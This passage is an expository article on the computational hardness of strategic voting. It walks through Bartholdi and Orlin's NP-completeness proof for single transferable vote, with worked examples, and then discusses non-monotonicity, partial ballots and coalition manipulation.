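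The proof reduces from an NP-complete problem called 3,4-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", in which each variable can be true or false. Each clause contains three different variables, any of which may be negated, and each variable appears in four clauses. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause has at least one true part. The reduction creates a candidate for each clause, a pair of candidates (x and not-x) for each variable, the candidate p, and extra candidates who adjust the scores. The other voters' ballots leave x and not-x tied in each pair and settle every other head-to-head contest by two votes, which one more voter cannot overturn. The last voter can therefore decide only the tied contests. All the clause candidates tie with p for the highest Copeland score but are three points behind on the tie-break. Each of them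 has beaten the three candidates who represent the parts of its clause, and gains a tie-break point for each of those three who wins their tied contest. So a clause candidate catches up with p only if all three win. If we call a part true when its candidate loses, p stays ahead of every clause candidate exactly when every clause has a true part.

The same argument applies to chess. If x plays not-x in the last round of a round-robin tournament, deciding whether some set of results would make p the winner is NP-complete, even though each player has at most one game left. Bartholdi and colleagues remark that a team could therefore find it hard to play strategically when tie-breaks will decide the tournament.

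The greedy algorithm does not work here because the tie-break score is not monotone. Swapping x and not-x on the ballot can change a clause candidate's score even when that candidate is ranked above both. As Conitzer and Walsh explain, a candidate's score can depend on the order of the candidates below it, so the algorithm cannot compute the score until the ballot is complete.

Copeland's rule is easy to manipulate without this tie-break, so the difficulty comes entirely from elections with a tie for first place. Obraztsova and colleagues found that Borda and maximin also become NP-hard to manipulate under some tie-breaking rules, even ones that depend only on which candidates have tied. But Borda remains easy to manipulate if officials draw lots among the tied candidates.

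### Why the algorithm fails for STV

Under STV, the first step can be a mistake. Suppose there are three candidates and 14 voters, one of whom wants to elect a. Of the other 13, five rank a first, four vote b > a > c, and four vote c > b > a. If b and c tie for last place, the tie-break removes c.

The algorithm puts candidate a at the top of the fourteenth ballot. The scores are then six for a, four for b and four for c, and the tie-break removes c. All four of c's ballots pass to b, who beats a by 8 to 6. This happens whether the fourteenth ballot ranks b or c second, so the algorithm finds no candidate to put in second place and reports that no ballot elects a.

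But the ballot c, a, b does elect a. It gives a five first-choice votes, b four and c five, so b is eliminated. All four of b's ballots pass to a, who beats c by 9 to 5.

No other definition of the scores would be both responsive and monotone. Suppose STV had such a score function, and compare the ballots c, a, b and a, c, b. Candidate b is last on both, so b's score is the same. Candidate a has more candidates below on the second ballot, so a's score is at least as high as with the first. Since a wins with the first ballot, a outscores b with it. Then a must also outscore b with the second ballot, which contradicts the fact that b wins with that ballot.

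Moving a from second place to first on one ballot therefore makes a lose instead of win. Menton and Singh recall that Doron and Kronick called STV a "perverse social choice function" in 1977 because a candidate can lose by gaining support.

If an STV ballot ranks p first, the order of the other candidates doesn't affect whether p wins, because the ballot counts for p as long as p remains in the count. So the greedy algorithm in effect tests only whether ranking p first makes p win. If it doesn't, the manipulator has to decide which candidates to put above p, and in what order.

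The failure of one algorithm does not show that the problem is hard. The greedy algorithm fails in the same way in the 14-voter election under plurality with runoff, where the two candidates with the most first choices go to a final round. Yet Conitzer and Walsh list that rule among those that one voter can manipulate in polynomial time. With m candidates, the voter only has to test m ballots, one with each candidate in first place, and p second whenever someone else is first. These ballots are enough because only the first choice affects who reaches the final, and if p gets there, the ballot counts for p unless the opponent is ranked first.

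With three candidates, STV and plurality with runoff are the same rule, so this shortcut works for both. With more candidates, an STV ballot can keep one candidate in for a few rounds, then transfer to another when that candidate is eliminated and affect a later elimination. Each name above p can change which candidates are still in the count when the ballot reaches the next name. With 20 candidates, the names above p can be chosen and ordered in about 330 quadrillion ways. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, built their NP-completeness proof on these choices.

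## The 1991 proof: an exact-cover problem inside an STV election

Bartholdi and Orlin proved their theorem by turning a problem about sets into an STV election in which every ballot but one is already known. The last voter can elect candidate c if and only if the set problem has a solution, so a fast way to find a ballot that elects c would also solve the set problem quickly.

### Exact cover by 3-sets

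The puzzle consists of 3k elements, numbered 1 to 3k, and a list of q triples of these elements. The question is whether some k of the triples cover every element. Since k triples contain at most 3k elements, any k triples that cover them all must cover each one exactly once, which is why the problem is called exact cover by 3-sets.

Suppose there are six elements, so that k = 2, and three triples: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}. The first and second triples form an exact cover. The first and third do not, because they cover element 3 twice and miss element 6. The second and third miss elements 1 and 2.

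Three triples give only three pairs to try, but the number of choices grows quickly. With 60 elements and 80 triples, there are about 3.5 billion billion ways to choose 20 triples. The problem is NP-complete, for which *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2018) cites Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook. The proof can assume that k is at least 2 and q at least 3, because the other cases are trivial. If k = 1, any single triple is a solution, and with one or two triples there is almost nothing to search.

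### The plan of the election

Someone solving the puzzle must decide whether to include each of the q triples. The chosen triples must cover every element, and there can be no more than k of them. In the election, the last ballot encodes these decisions, and the count determines whether they meet both conditions.

The two serious contenders are c, whom the last voter wants to elect, and w. Candidate c starts one vote ahead, with 12q votes to w's 12q − 1. But all the other voters who do not rank c first prefer w to c, so their ballots cannot transfer to c while w is still in the count. If w receives a large block of these votes, c can never catch up, so c can win only if w is eliminated first.

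The blocks belong to d_0 and the candidates d_1, …, d_3k, one for each element. Their supporters all rank w second. Each d candidate starts with fewer votes than w, so unless it gains some, it will be eliminated before w and its votes will go to w. Choosing a triple gives two extra votes to each of the d candidates for its three elements, which lifts them above w. Leaving a triple out gives two extra votes to d_0, which rises above w only if at least q − k triples are left out. All the d candidates therefore end up above w only if the chosen triples cover every element and number at most k.

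The remaining candidates carry out the decisions. There are 5q + 3k + 3 candidates in all.

| Candidates | Number | Job |
|---|---|---|
| c and w | 2 | The two contenders |
| a_i and ā_i, for each triple i | 2q | A switch, which a single vote can set |
| b_i and b̄_i, for each triple i | 2q | A record of the decision: b_i goes out early if triple i is chosen, b̄_i if it is not |
| d_1 to d_3k | 3k | One for each element; d_j goes out before w if no chosen triple contains j |
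| d_0 | 1 | Goes out before w if more than k triples are chosen |
| g_i, for each triple i | q | Absorbs the votes that a_i and ā_i leave behind |

### The ballots

Menton and Singh, whose proof follows Bartholdi and Orlin's, list all the other voters' ballots. The table gives that list with one correction. It shows only the start of each ranking, because the order of the remaining names does not affect whether c wins.

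| First choice | Ballots | Starting score |
|---|---|---|
| c | 12q: c, w | 12q |
| w | 12q − 1: w, c | 12q − 1 |
| d_0 | 10q + 2k: d_0, w, c | 10q + 2k |
| each d_j from d_1 to d_3k | 12q − 2: d_j, w, c | 12q − 2 |
| each g_i | 12q: g_i, w, c | 12q |
| each b_i | 6q + 4i − 5: b_i, b̄_i, w, c; and for each of the three elements j in triple i, 2: b_i, d_j, w, c | 6q + 4i + 1 |
| each b̄_i | 6q + 4i − 1: b̄_i, b_i, w, c; and 2: b̄_i, d_0, w, c | 6q + 4i + 1 |
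| each a_i | 6q + 4i − 3: a_i, g_i, w, c; 1: a_i, b_i, g_i, w, c; and 2: a_i, ā_i, g_i, w, c | 6q + 4i |
| each ā_i | 6q + 4i − 3: ā_i, g_i, w, c; 1: ā_i, b̄_i, g_i, w, c; and 2: ā_i, a_i, g_i, w, c | 6q + 4i |

The correction puts g_i ahead of w in the small groups in the last two rows. Menton and Singh's version leaves g_i out of these groups, so one ballot reads a_i, b_i, w, c and two read a_i, ā_i, w, c. Both switch candidates for a triple are eliminated early, and so is one of b_i and b̄_i. Without g_i, five of these ballots would then pass to w for every triple. The first triple alone would raise w from 12q − 1 votes to 12q + 4, while c can have at most 12q + 1, so c would lose even when the puzzle has a solution. With g_i included, the five ballots do not pass to w. Dey and colleagues include g_i in the small groups. They adapt the reduction to the question of whether a voter under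 suspicion could have gained by misreporting, and prove that this is also NP-complete for STV.

A reduction has to run in polynomial time, so the election can't be enormously larger than the puzzle. Adding up the table gives 44q² + 36kq + 44q − 4k − 1 voters. The puzzle with 60 elements and 80 triples becomes an election with 463 candidates and 342,639 voters, plus the one whose ballot is missing, and a computer could write out those 342,639 ballots in seconds.

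### How one vote sets a switch

The switch for triple i starts with a tie. Write s for 6q + 4i. The other voters give a_i and ā_i s votes each, and b_i and b̄_i s + 1 each. If the last voter's ballot currently counts for a_i, it breaks the tie, and the following happens:

1. Candidate ā_i has the lowest score, s, and goes out. One of its ballots passes to b̄_i, two pass to a_i, and the rest pass to g_i.
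2. Now a_i has s + 3 votes, b̄_i has s + 2 and b_i has s + 1, so b_i goes out. Two of its ballots pass to each of the three d candidates for triple i. The remaining s − 5 pass to b̄_i, which rises to 2s − 3, well above 12q.
3. Candidate a_i is now lowest, with s + 3, and goes out. The last voter's ballot moves on to its next name, and the others pass to g_i.

In this case, the ballot selects triple i. If it counts for ā_i instead, the barred and unbarred candidates swap roles, so a_i is eliminated first, then b̄_i, then ā_i. Two ballots transfer from b̄_i to d_0 and none to the d candidates for the elements, so triple i is not selected.

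Candidates b_i and b̄_i are otherwise tied, so the single ballot that passes from ā_i to b̄_i, or from a_i to b_i, breaks the tie. The result of the earlier tie between a_i and ā_i therefore determines the result of this one. The two ballots that pass between a_i and ā_i keep the surviving switch candidate in the count until b_i or b̄_i is eliminated.

The last voter's ballot then transfers to its next choice, because the candidate it helped has also been eliminated. One ballot can therefore set every switch. The 4i in the scores puts the triples in order. The candidates for triple 2 start four votes above those for triple 1, so the count finishes with triple 1 before it reaches triple 2. A voter who wants to set all the switches must rank the candidates in the same order. If the ballot begins a_2, a_1, it still counts for a_2 when triple 1 is decided, so it cannot break the tie between a_1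 and ā_1.

### An election with 24 candidates

Now take the puzzle with triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}. Here q = 3 and k = 2, which gives 24 candidates and 735 other voters. The starting scores are:

- 36 for c and 35 for w
- 34 for d_0 and for each of d_1 to d_6
- 36 for each of g_1, g_2 and g_3
- 23 for b_1 and b̄_1, 27 for b_2 and b̄_2, and 31 for b_3 and b̄_3
- 22 for a_1 and ā_1, 26 for a_2 and ā_2, and 30 for a_3 and ā_3

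The solution takes triples 1 and 2 and leaves out triple 3, so the last voter's ballot begins a_1, a_2, ā_3, c.

| Removal | Candidate | Score | Where the ballots go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ā_1 | 22 | 19 to g_1, 2 to a_1, 1 to b̄_1 |
| 2 | b_1 | 23 | 17 to b̄_1, 2 each to d_1, d_2 and d_3 |
| 3 | a_1 | 25 | 24 to g_1, the last voter's to a_2 |
| 4 | ā_2 | 26 | 23 to g_2, 2 to a_2, 1 to b̄_2 |
| 5 | b_2 | 27 | 21 to b̄_2, 2 each to d_4, d_5 and d_6 |
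| 6 | a_2 | 29 | 28 to g_2, the last voter's to ā_3 |
| 7 | a_3 | 30 | 27 to g_3, 2 to ā_3, 1 to b_3 |
| 8 | b̄_3 | 31 | 29 to b_3, 2 to d_0 |
| 9 | ā_3 | 33 | 32 to g_3, the last voter's to c |
| 10 | w | 35 | 35 to c |

After the ninth removal, w is lowest with 35 votes, while all seven d candidates have 36 and c has 37. The rest are further ahead: b̄_1 has 41, b̄_2 has 49, b_3 has 61, and the three g candidates have 79, 87 and 95. When w goes out, c rises to 72. The d candidates go out next, and since w is no longer there to receive their ballots, all 252 pass to c, bringing it to 324. Removing b̄_1 and b̄_2 then adds 88, giving c a majority with 412 of the 736 votes.

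If the last voter had ranked c first, the ballot would have counted for c throughout, and the tie-break would have had to set all three switches. If it removes each ā_i before a_i, then b_1, b_2 and b_3 are all eliminated, so all three triples are chosen. The d candidates for the elements then have at least 36 votes each, but d_0 has gained none and is lowest with 34. Its ballots bring w to 69 votes against 37 for c, and w goes on to win. A voter whose favourite is c therefore does better by ranking c below three candidates who cannot win, a kind of ballot the 1989 greedy algorithm never produces.

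A voter who chooses triples 1 and 3 also fails. The ballot a_1, ā_2, a_3, c gives d_0 the two votes it needs, and d_3 gains four because element 3 is in both triples. But d_6 gains nothing and is eliminated with 34 votes. These all pass to w, which again has 69 votes to c's 37.

There are 24! possible ballots, or about 620 billion trillion, but the three switches can be set in only eight ways. The table shows what happens when the last voter sets each switch in order and then ranks c.

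| Ballot begins | Triples chosen | Lowest after nine removals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ā_1, ā_2, ā_3, c | none | d_1 to d_6, with 34 | w |
| a_1, ā_2, ā_3, c | 1 | d_4, d_5, d_6, with 34 | w |
| ā_1, a_2, ā_3, c | 2 | d_1, d_2, d_3, with 34 | w |
| ā_1, ā_2, a_3, c | 3 | d_1, d_2, d_6, with 34 | w |
| a_1, a_2, ā_3, c | 1 and 2 | w, with 35 | c |
| a_1, ā_2, a_3, c | 1 and 3 | d_6, with 34 | w |
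| ā_1, a_2, a_3, c | 2 and 3 | d_1, d_2, with 34 | w |
| a_1, a_2, a_3, c | 1, 2 and 3 | d_0, with 34 | w |

With q triples there are 2^q settings. For 80 triples that is about 1.2 trillion trillion, too many to try one by one. A voter who could solve the puzzle another way would not need to try them all.

### If there is an exact cover, c can win

The general case works like the example. Given an exact cover, the last voter goes through the triples in order, listing a_i if triple i is in the cover and ā_i if it is not, and then lists c. The switches then work as described, and the first 3q candidates eliminated are every a_i and ā_i, together with b_i for each chosen triple and b̄_i for each of the others.

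Each element belongs to exactly one chosen triple, so each of d_1 to d_3k has gained two votes and now has 12q. Candidate d_0 has gained two votes for each of the q − k triples left out, which brings it to 10q + 2k + 2(q − k) = 12q. Candidate w still has 12q − 1, since no ballot has passed to w, and c has 12q + 1, including the last voter's. Every other remaining candidate has more than 12q. So w is eliminated, which raises c to 24q.

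Each g_i now has 24q + 8i − 1 votes, slightly more than c. The 3k + 1 candidates from d_0 to d_3k have the fewest votes, 12q each, so they are eliminated next, and all their ballots pass to c. Candidate c then has 36q(k + 1) votes, which is at least 108q. No other remaining candidate can ever have more than 32q, and almost every ballot transferred from then on goes to c, so c wins.

### If c can win, there is an exact cover

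The other direction is harder because the proof must cover every ballot the last voter might cast, including ones that ignore the switches or rank a b or a d candidate first. Any ballot adds only one vote to one candidate at a time, which is too little to disrupt the order of the first 3q removals.

To see this, suppose the count has reached triple i, and again let s = 6q + 4i. Without the last voter's vote, a_i and ā_i have s votes each, b_i and b̄_i have s + 1, and every other remaining candidate has at least s + 4. The last vote can save at most one of a_i and ā_i, so one of them is eliminated first. Suppose it is ā_i. Then a_i and b̄_i have s + 2 votes and b_i has s + 1, again without the last vote. Even with it, none of the three has more than s + 3, so they are still the lowest three.

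If b_i or b̄_i is eliminated next, the other rises above 12q and a_i is eliminated third. The extra vote could instead create a tie that leads to a_i being eliminated second. Then b_i gains one vote from a_i, and either b_i or b̄_i is eliminated third. The same argument applies if a_i is eliminated first. So the three eliminations always remove a_i, ā_i and exactly one of b_i and b̄_i, and the count moves on to the next triple.

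After 3q removals, call triple i chosen if b_i has gone out. The last voter may have chosen it deliberately, or a tie-break may have done so. Suppose the chosen triples are not an exact cover. There are two ways this can happen:

- There are more than k chosen triples. Then fewer than q − k triples have given votes to d_0, and d_0 has at most 12q − 2.
- There are at most k chosen triples, but they miss some element j. Then d_j has gained nothing and still has 12q − 2.

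Either way, some d candidate has at most 12q − 2 votes from the other voters, while w has 12q − 1 and every candidate other than w and the d group has at least 12q. So a d candidate is eliminated next, provided the last voter's ballot does not change this. All of that candidate's ballots pass to w, who then has more than 22q votes. Candidate c has at most 12q + 1 and cannot gain any more until w is eliminated. But w cannot be eliminated while c, with fewer votes, remains, so c loses.

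Therefore, c can win only if the chosen triples are an exact cover. Together with the previous direction, this means that Effective Preference has the same answer as the puzzle. Effective Preference under STV is thus NP-hard, and since it is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

### The tie between d and w

Menton and Singh's proof does not address the proviso about the last voter's ballot. They observe that the uncovered d_j has 12q − 2 votes while every other remaining candidate has at least 12q − 1, and conclude that d_j is eliminated. But the last voter can add a vote to d_j, which would tie it with w.

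The 24-candidate election shows the problem. Suppose the ballot begins a_1, ā_2, a_3, d_6, c. This order corresponds to choosing triples 1 and 3, which miss element 6, but after the ninth removal the ballot counts for d_6. Candidates d_6 and w then have 35 votes each. If the tie-break removes w, c receives w's 35 ballots and wins, even though triples 1 and 3 are not an exact cover. This puzzle does have an exact cover, so the answer is still correct. But if the second triple were {2, 5, 6} instead of {4, 5, 6}, there would be no exact cover and the same ballot would still elect c.

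The simplest remedy is a tie-breaking order that removes every d candidate before w. The person constructing the election can choose this order because it is part of the rule and c still wins whenever there is an exact cover.

The proof can also avoid relying on the tie-break by including two copies of every ballot except the last voter's. An uncovered d_j then has 24q − 4 votes, and the last voter can raise it only to 24q − 3, which is still below w's 24q − 2. The switches work as before, because a_i and ā_i are still tied and one vote is still enough to separate them. The ballot built from an exact cover elects c however officials break ties, and no ballot elects c if no exact cover exists.

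### Why a single voter needs the switches

The a candidates make the construction much longer, and a proof for a group of manipulators can omit them. In *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes*, Han, Marian and Xia (2023) ask whether a given candidate could still win an election when some ballots, such as delayed postal votes, have not arrived. Mathematically this is coalitional manipulation, with the missing ballots in place of the manipulators' ballots. They prove it NP-complete for STV with a similar reduction that has no a or g candidates.

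Their version uses a restricted form of the puzzle with q elements and q triples, in which every element is in exactly three triples. An exact cover then has q/3 triples, and the election has q/3 missing ballots. Candidates b_i and b̄_i start tied, and the tie-break eliminates b̄_i unless a missing ballot ranks it first. Such a ballot eliminates b_i instead, which chooses triple i directly.

But b̄_i then stays in the count, and the ballot stays with it. As Han and colleagues point out, that vote cannot help another candidate of the same kind. Choosing q/3 triples therefore takes q/3 missing ballots, one for each triple. In Bartholdi and Orlin's election, the vote goes to a switch candidate who soon drops out, so the same ballot can go on to the next triple.

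A lone voter needs a long ballot to do this, with one name for each triple before c. The construction no longer works if voters may rank only a few candidates. Han and colleagues show that when the maximum ballot length and the number of missing ballots are both fixed, a computer can try every possibility in polynomial time. In the election with 463 candidates, a voter who may rank only three has about 99 million possible ballots. The ballot that encodes a solution to the puzzle has to list 80 switch candidates before c.

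## What the 1991 theorem establishes beside Gibbard-Satterthwaite

Bartholdi and Orlin's 1991 theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no fast program can correctly decide, for every STV election, whether one more ballot could elect a given candidate. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, for any number of candidates from three up and any number of voters from two up, there are STV elections in which some voter gains by lying. The 1991 theorem does not change this, so STV is as manipulable as before.

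A rule with a quick count can be hard to manipulate in this sense only if it is manipulable. Suppose such a rule is strategy-proof. Then we can find out whether a voter can elect c by running the count once, with a ballot that ranks c first and the other candidates in any order. If c loses, no other ballot elects c. If one did, a voter whose true ranking matched the tested ballot would gain by casting the other one, which contradicts strategy-proofness. One count therefore answers Effective Preference. A manipulable rule is not always hard to manipulate, however. Voters can manipulate the Borda count, and the greedy algorithm quickly finds them a ballot that does so.

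Both theorems guarantee only that certain elections exist. For each rule it covers, Gibbard-Satterthwaite guarantees at least one profile where a voter gains by lying. If P ≠ NP, the 1991 theorem guarantees that every fast program gets some elections wrong, but these may differ from program to program. No single election is hard in this sense. For example, a program that always prints the ballot a_1, a_2, ā_3, c gives the right answer for the 24-candidate election, though it is useless for almost all others.

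Gibbard-Satterthwaite shows that nearly all voting rules can be manipulated, while the hardness result distinguishes STV from rules for which a successful manipulation is computationally easy to find. Bartholdi and Orlin called STV "apparently unique among voting schemes in actual use today" in its resistance to manipulation, as quoted in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010). According to Conitzer and Walsh, researchers have since proved single-voter manipulation NP-hard for a few other rules, including ranked pairs and two elimination versions of the Borda count.

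### Electing c and gaining by a lie

A voter deciding whether to lie wants to know, without having a particular candidate in mind, whether any ballot would elect someone they prefer to the sincere winner, the candidate who wins if they vote sincerely.

A voter can determine whether lying would get them a better result by solving Effective Preference for each candidate they prefer to the one who would win if they voted sincerely. A fast method for Effective Preference would therefore also answer this question quickly.

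That argument doesn't rule out that the question about lying could still be easier than Effective Preference. To rule this out, we have to show that answering the question about lying also lets us answer Effective Preference. We can do this for the election built from the exact-cover puzzle because only c and w can win it. Whichever of them stays in longer receives the other's roughly 12q ballots and a large block from the d candidates, and no one else can catch up.

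If the last voter's true ranking puts c first, one count with that ballot shows whether c wins. If c wins, the answer to Effective Preference is yes. Otherwise w wins, and the voter can gain only by electing c, so a false ballot can help the voter exactly when some ballot elects c. A fast method for detecting whether a false ballot can help would therefore solve the exact-cover problem, which makes detecting this NP-hard too.

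Conitzer and Walsh also describe a destructive version of the problem, in which the voter only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning. It is NP-hard under STV by the same argument, because in these elections the only way to stop w is to elect c.

### What the assumptions do to the result

The theorem assumes that the voter knows every other ballot, which makes the result stronger. Narodytska and Walsh point out in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* that hardness under complete information directly implies hardness when the votes are uncertain. A program that handles any degree of uncertainty must also handle the case with none, which is already hard.

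Political scientists have often defended STV on the grounds that voters know too little to manipulate it. Gallagher (2013), in *Monotonicity and non-monotonicity at PR-STV elections*, cites Bowler and Grofman, who argued that a tactical voter would need to know everyone else's rankings and also plan for other voters making similar calculations. They concluded that it makes little sense to do anything but vote sincerely. The 1991 theorem holds even if a voter knows every ballot. Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2011 result of McLennan's that uncertainty does not make any voting system strategy-proof, because a voter with uncertain information can still sometimes expect a better outcome by misreporting their preferences.

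The theorem also places no limit on the number of candidates. This weakens the result, because the problem is no longer hard for a single voter once that number is fixed.

The elections in the proof are also unusually close, with an exact tie for every triple, so one ballot can decide many eliminations. Carrasco and colleagues consider the complexity largely irrelevant to large elections because one vote is very unlikely to change even one elimination and has a negligible chance of changing several. When only one elimination is that close, the voter has two possible sequences of eliminations to compare and can run the count for each.

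Fixed tie-breaking matters less, because the version of the 1991 election with doubled ballots works however officials break ties. Narodytska and Walsh assume that ties go the manipulator's way, so the evidence for a "yes" has to include the tie-breaks as well as the ballot. If officials draw lots, this assumption amounts to asking whether the manipulator can give the preferred candidate any chance of winning.

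The result is not limited to single-seat elections. The 24-candidate election becomes a two-seat election if we add a second seat, a candidate z and 369 voters who rank z first. With 1,105 voters the quota is 369, so z is elected immediately with no surplus. The other 736 ballots decide the second seat, which requires 369 votes, a bare majority of those ballots, as in the original election. If z's supporters all rank w second, the last voter cannot help c by ranking z first, because nearly all of the resulting one-vote surplus goes to w.

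### Ballots that leave candidates out

The 1991 theorem assumes that everyone ranks every candidate, but few voters do so when it is optional. Narodytska and Walsh report figures from Dublin North in Ireland's 1992 general election, where 43,941 voters could rank up to 12 candidates. The median voter ranked four, and only 8.3% ranked them all.

Narodytska and Walsh prove that under STV, any voter or coalition that can elect a candidate with partial ballots can also elect that candidate with complete ones. If partial ballots did give manipulators new possibilities, a theorem about complete ballots might not apply to elections that allow partial ones.

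To see why, suppose a partial ballot helps to elect p. The voter can complete it by adding p at the end, if p is missing, and then the remaining candidates in any order. If p was already on the ballot, the added names don't matter, because p is never eliminated and so the ballot never moves past p. If p was added, the ballot now counts for p in the rounds where it would otherwise have dropped out. This gives p an extra vote in those rounds without taking one from anyone else, so the same candidates are eliminated in the same order and p still wins.

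Under the Borda count, by contrast, shortening a ballot can help a manipulator. Suppose three voters rank four candidates p, a, b, c, then b, c, a, p, then c, a, b, p. If first to fourth place earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, a, b and c have 5 points each and p has 3. A fourth voter who wants p to win can raise p to 6, but on a complete ballot whichever candidate the voter ranks second rises to 7 and wins. If the rules let the voter list only p, giving p 3 points and the others none, p wins by 6 to 5. Narodytska and Walsh mention that the French Academy dropped the Borda count partly because its members had learned to manipulate it by shortening their lists.

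Allowing partial ballots can remove the hardness of manipulation under Borda. Finding ballots for two manipulators is NP-hard when the ballots must be complete, but under this scoring both can list only p. Under STV, the problem stays NP-complete with partial ballots.

### When more support makes a candidate lose

The 1991 paper contains a second theorem, about monotonicity. A rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on some ballots, while the other candidates stay in the same order, never makes the winner lose. The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem used a stronger property, which requires the winner to keep winning even if the other candidates also change places, as long as none of them overtakes the winner. Plurality and Borda are monotonic in the weaker sense, although both are manipulable, while STV is not monotonic in either sense.

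*Monotonicity* (Woodall 1995) gives an example with 30 voters, of whom 11 rank a > b > c, 10 rank b > c > a, and 9 rank c > a > b. Candidate c is eliminated first, and a wins. Just before the announcement, officials discover that two of the b > c > a ballots actually read a > b > c. They correct the count, and a loses. The table extends the example to other numbers of corrected ballots.

| Ballots moved from b, c, a to a, b, c | Scores of a, b, c | Goes out first | Result |
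|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11, 10, 9 | c | a wins by 20 to 10 |
| 1 | 12, 9, 9 | b or c (tie) | c wins by 18 to 12, or a by 21 to 9 |
| 2 | 13, 8, 9 | b | c wins by 17 to 13 |
| 3 | 14, 7, 9 | b | c wins by 16 to 14 |
| 4 | 15, 6, 9 | b | a and c tie, 15 to 15 |
| 5 | 16, 5, 9 | b | a wins by 16 to 14 |

The damage comes from b losing votes. Candidate a needs to face b in the final round, because c's ballots transfer to a and b's transfer to c. If two new voters had ranked a first, the scores would have been 13, 10 and 9, and a would still have won.

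Voters can also exploit a violation like this to manipulate the election. Suppose 13 voters truly prefer a to b and b to c, so that c wins as in the third row. Two of them can elect a, their favourite, by ranking a last. Sometimes one ballot is enough, as in the 24-candidate election, where the last voter defeats c by ranking c first.

Bartholdi and Orlin proved that recognising whether an STV election violates monotonicity is NP-complete. A violation is easy to check once the altered ballots are given, because anyone can compare them with the originals and run both counts. If changing one ballot is enough, the violation is also easy to find. There are n ballots, m candidates to move on each and m − 1 other places to put each candidate, so a program can try every combination. The number of combinations becomes too large to search only when several ballots may have to change together. Violations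 that require several changes are the ones that matter in large elections, because the share of profiles in which a single voter can cause a violation goes to zero as the number of voters grows, as *Stable Voting* (2021) notes.

### Whether a hidden flaw is less threatening

Bartholdi and Orlin drew a conclusion favourable to STV from the two theorems. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, they suggested that STV "might rise somewhat in our estimation", because its openness to strategic voting and its non-monotonicity are hard to recognise. Voters might perceive the distortions as random. According to Carrasco and colleagues, Bartholdi and Orlin also acknowledged that the complexity might confuse less sophisticated voters.

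The conclusion has some force for strategic voting, since voters cannot deliberately exploit an opportunity they fail to notice. But they may notice one without having a general method for finding them. Gallagher recalls the British Conservative Party's leadership contest of 2005, in which MPs eliminated the bottom candidate in successive ballots until two remained. In the second ballot David Cameron had 90 votes, David Davis 57 and Liam Fox 51. Some of Cameron's supporters were rumoured to be voting for Fox because they expected him to be easier to beat in the final vote among party members. Seven more such switches would have put Fox ahead of Davis by 58 to 57. Even if the rumour was false, it shows that MPs understood the tactic. The same tactic works under STV, as in the earlier 100-voter election.

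The conclusion is less convincing for non-monotonicity, which can change the winner without anyone trying to exploit it. Gallagher makes this objection by comparing non-monotonicity to a counting process that randomly alters some of the votes. No voter could exploit such a process, but hardly anyone would find it acceptable.

Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House had a violation of this kind. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) reconstructed the ballots in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,973 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked only Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated instead, and Begich would have beaten Peltola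 by 87,859 to 85,451.

Some voters also hurt themselves by turning out. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that if 6,000 of the people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, Begich would have won, a result these voters preferred. Fewer of them could have achieved this by voting strategically. By the published totals, Palin would have been eliminated if 2,582 of them had ranked Begich first.

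Woodall defends STV in a different way, which does not depend on the flaw being hidden. In the 30-voter example, 20 voters prefer a to b, 21 prefer b to c, and 19 prefer c to a. Whoever wins, a majority prefers another candidate, so Woodall argues that no candidate is wrongly elected and that STV makes a somewhat arbitrary choice among acceptable winners. But Woodall notes that monotonicity can fail without such a cycle. This happened in Alaska, where more voters preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse (87,859 to 79,451), and likewise Begich to Palin (101,217 to 63,618).

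Estimates of how often monotonicity fails vary widely. Gallagher cites Allard's calculation that the whole United Kingdom would have less than one failure a century if it elected its MPs from four-seat constituencies. Michael Dummett called this a "surely ludicrous underestimate" and thought 2% a conservative figure for single-seat elections with three candidates. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) found anomalies in one of 30 single-winner elections and 61 of 1,049 multi-winner elections. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only two earlier cases among hundreds of American ranked-choice elections.

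Such cases are easy to miss for reasons unrelated to NP-hardness. A former chief electoral officer for Northern Ireland reported no sign of the paradox in 22 years of STV elections, but Gallagher cautions that people won't see it in a result unless they know what to look for. With three candidates and complete ballot data, as in Alaska, checking for it takes only simple arithmetic. Graham-Squire and McCune add that the true number of American cases may be higher, because the ballot data for some elections are not public.

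## Coalitions and small numbers of candidates, 2002 to 2007

The 1991 theorem matters little in an election with five candidates. Of the 120 possible ballots, a voter who wants to elect p needs to try only 65, since the order of the names below p makes no difference. The voter can put none, one, two, three or all four of the other candidates above p, which gives 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65 ballots. A computer can run 65 counts almost instantly. Even with ten candidates, there are only about 3.6 million possible ballots.

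Coleman and Teague (2007), in *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, showed that manipulating STV is hard only if the number of voters, as well as the number of candidates, can grow without limit. To see why manipulation is easy with few voters, suppose ten people, including the manipulator, vote on a thousand candidates. At most ten candidates are anyone's first choice, and the count eliminates all the others before transferring any ballots. The manipulator therefore only has to choose a first name and an order for the nine or fewer other candidates who remain. That leaves at most 363 million ballots to try, out of 1000! possible ballots.

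Most real elections have many voters and few candidates. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm looked for manipulation problems that stay hard under these conditions. Finding a successful manipulation in such elections is not hard for a lone voter who knows the other ballots, so they turned to coalitions.

### Coalitions whose members have one vote each

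In the earlier 100-voter election, 40 voters rank c first, 30 rank a > b > c, 15 rank b > a > c, and 15 rank b > c > a. If ten of c's supporters form a coalition, the other 90 voters give each candidate 30 first-place votes.

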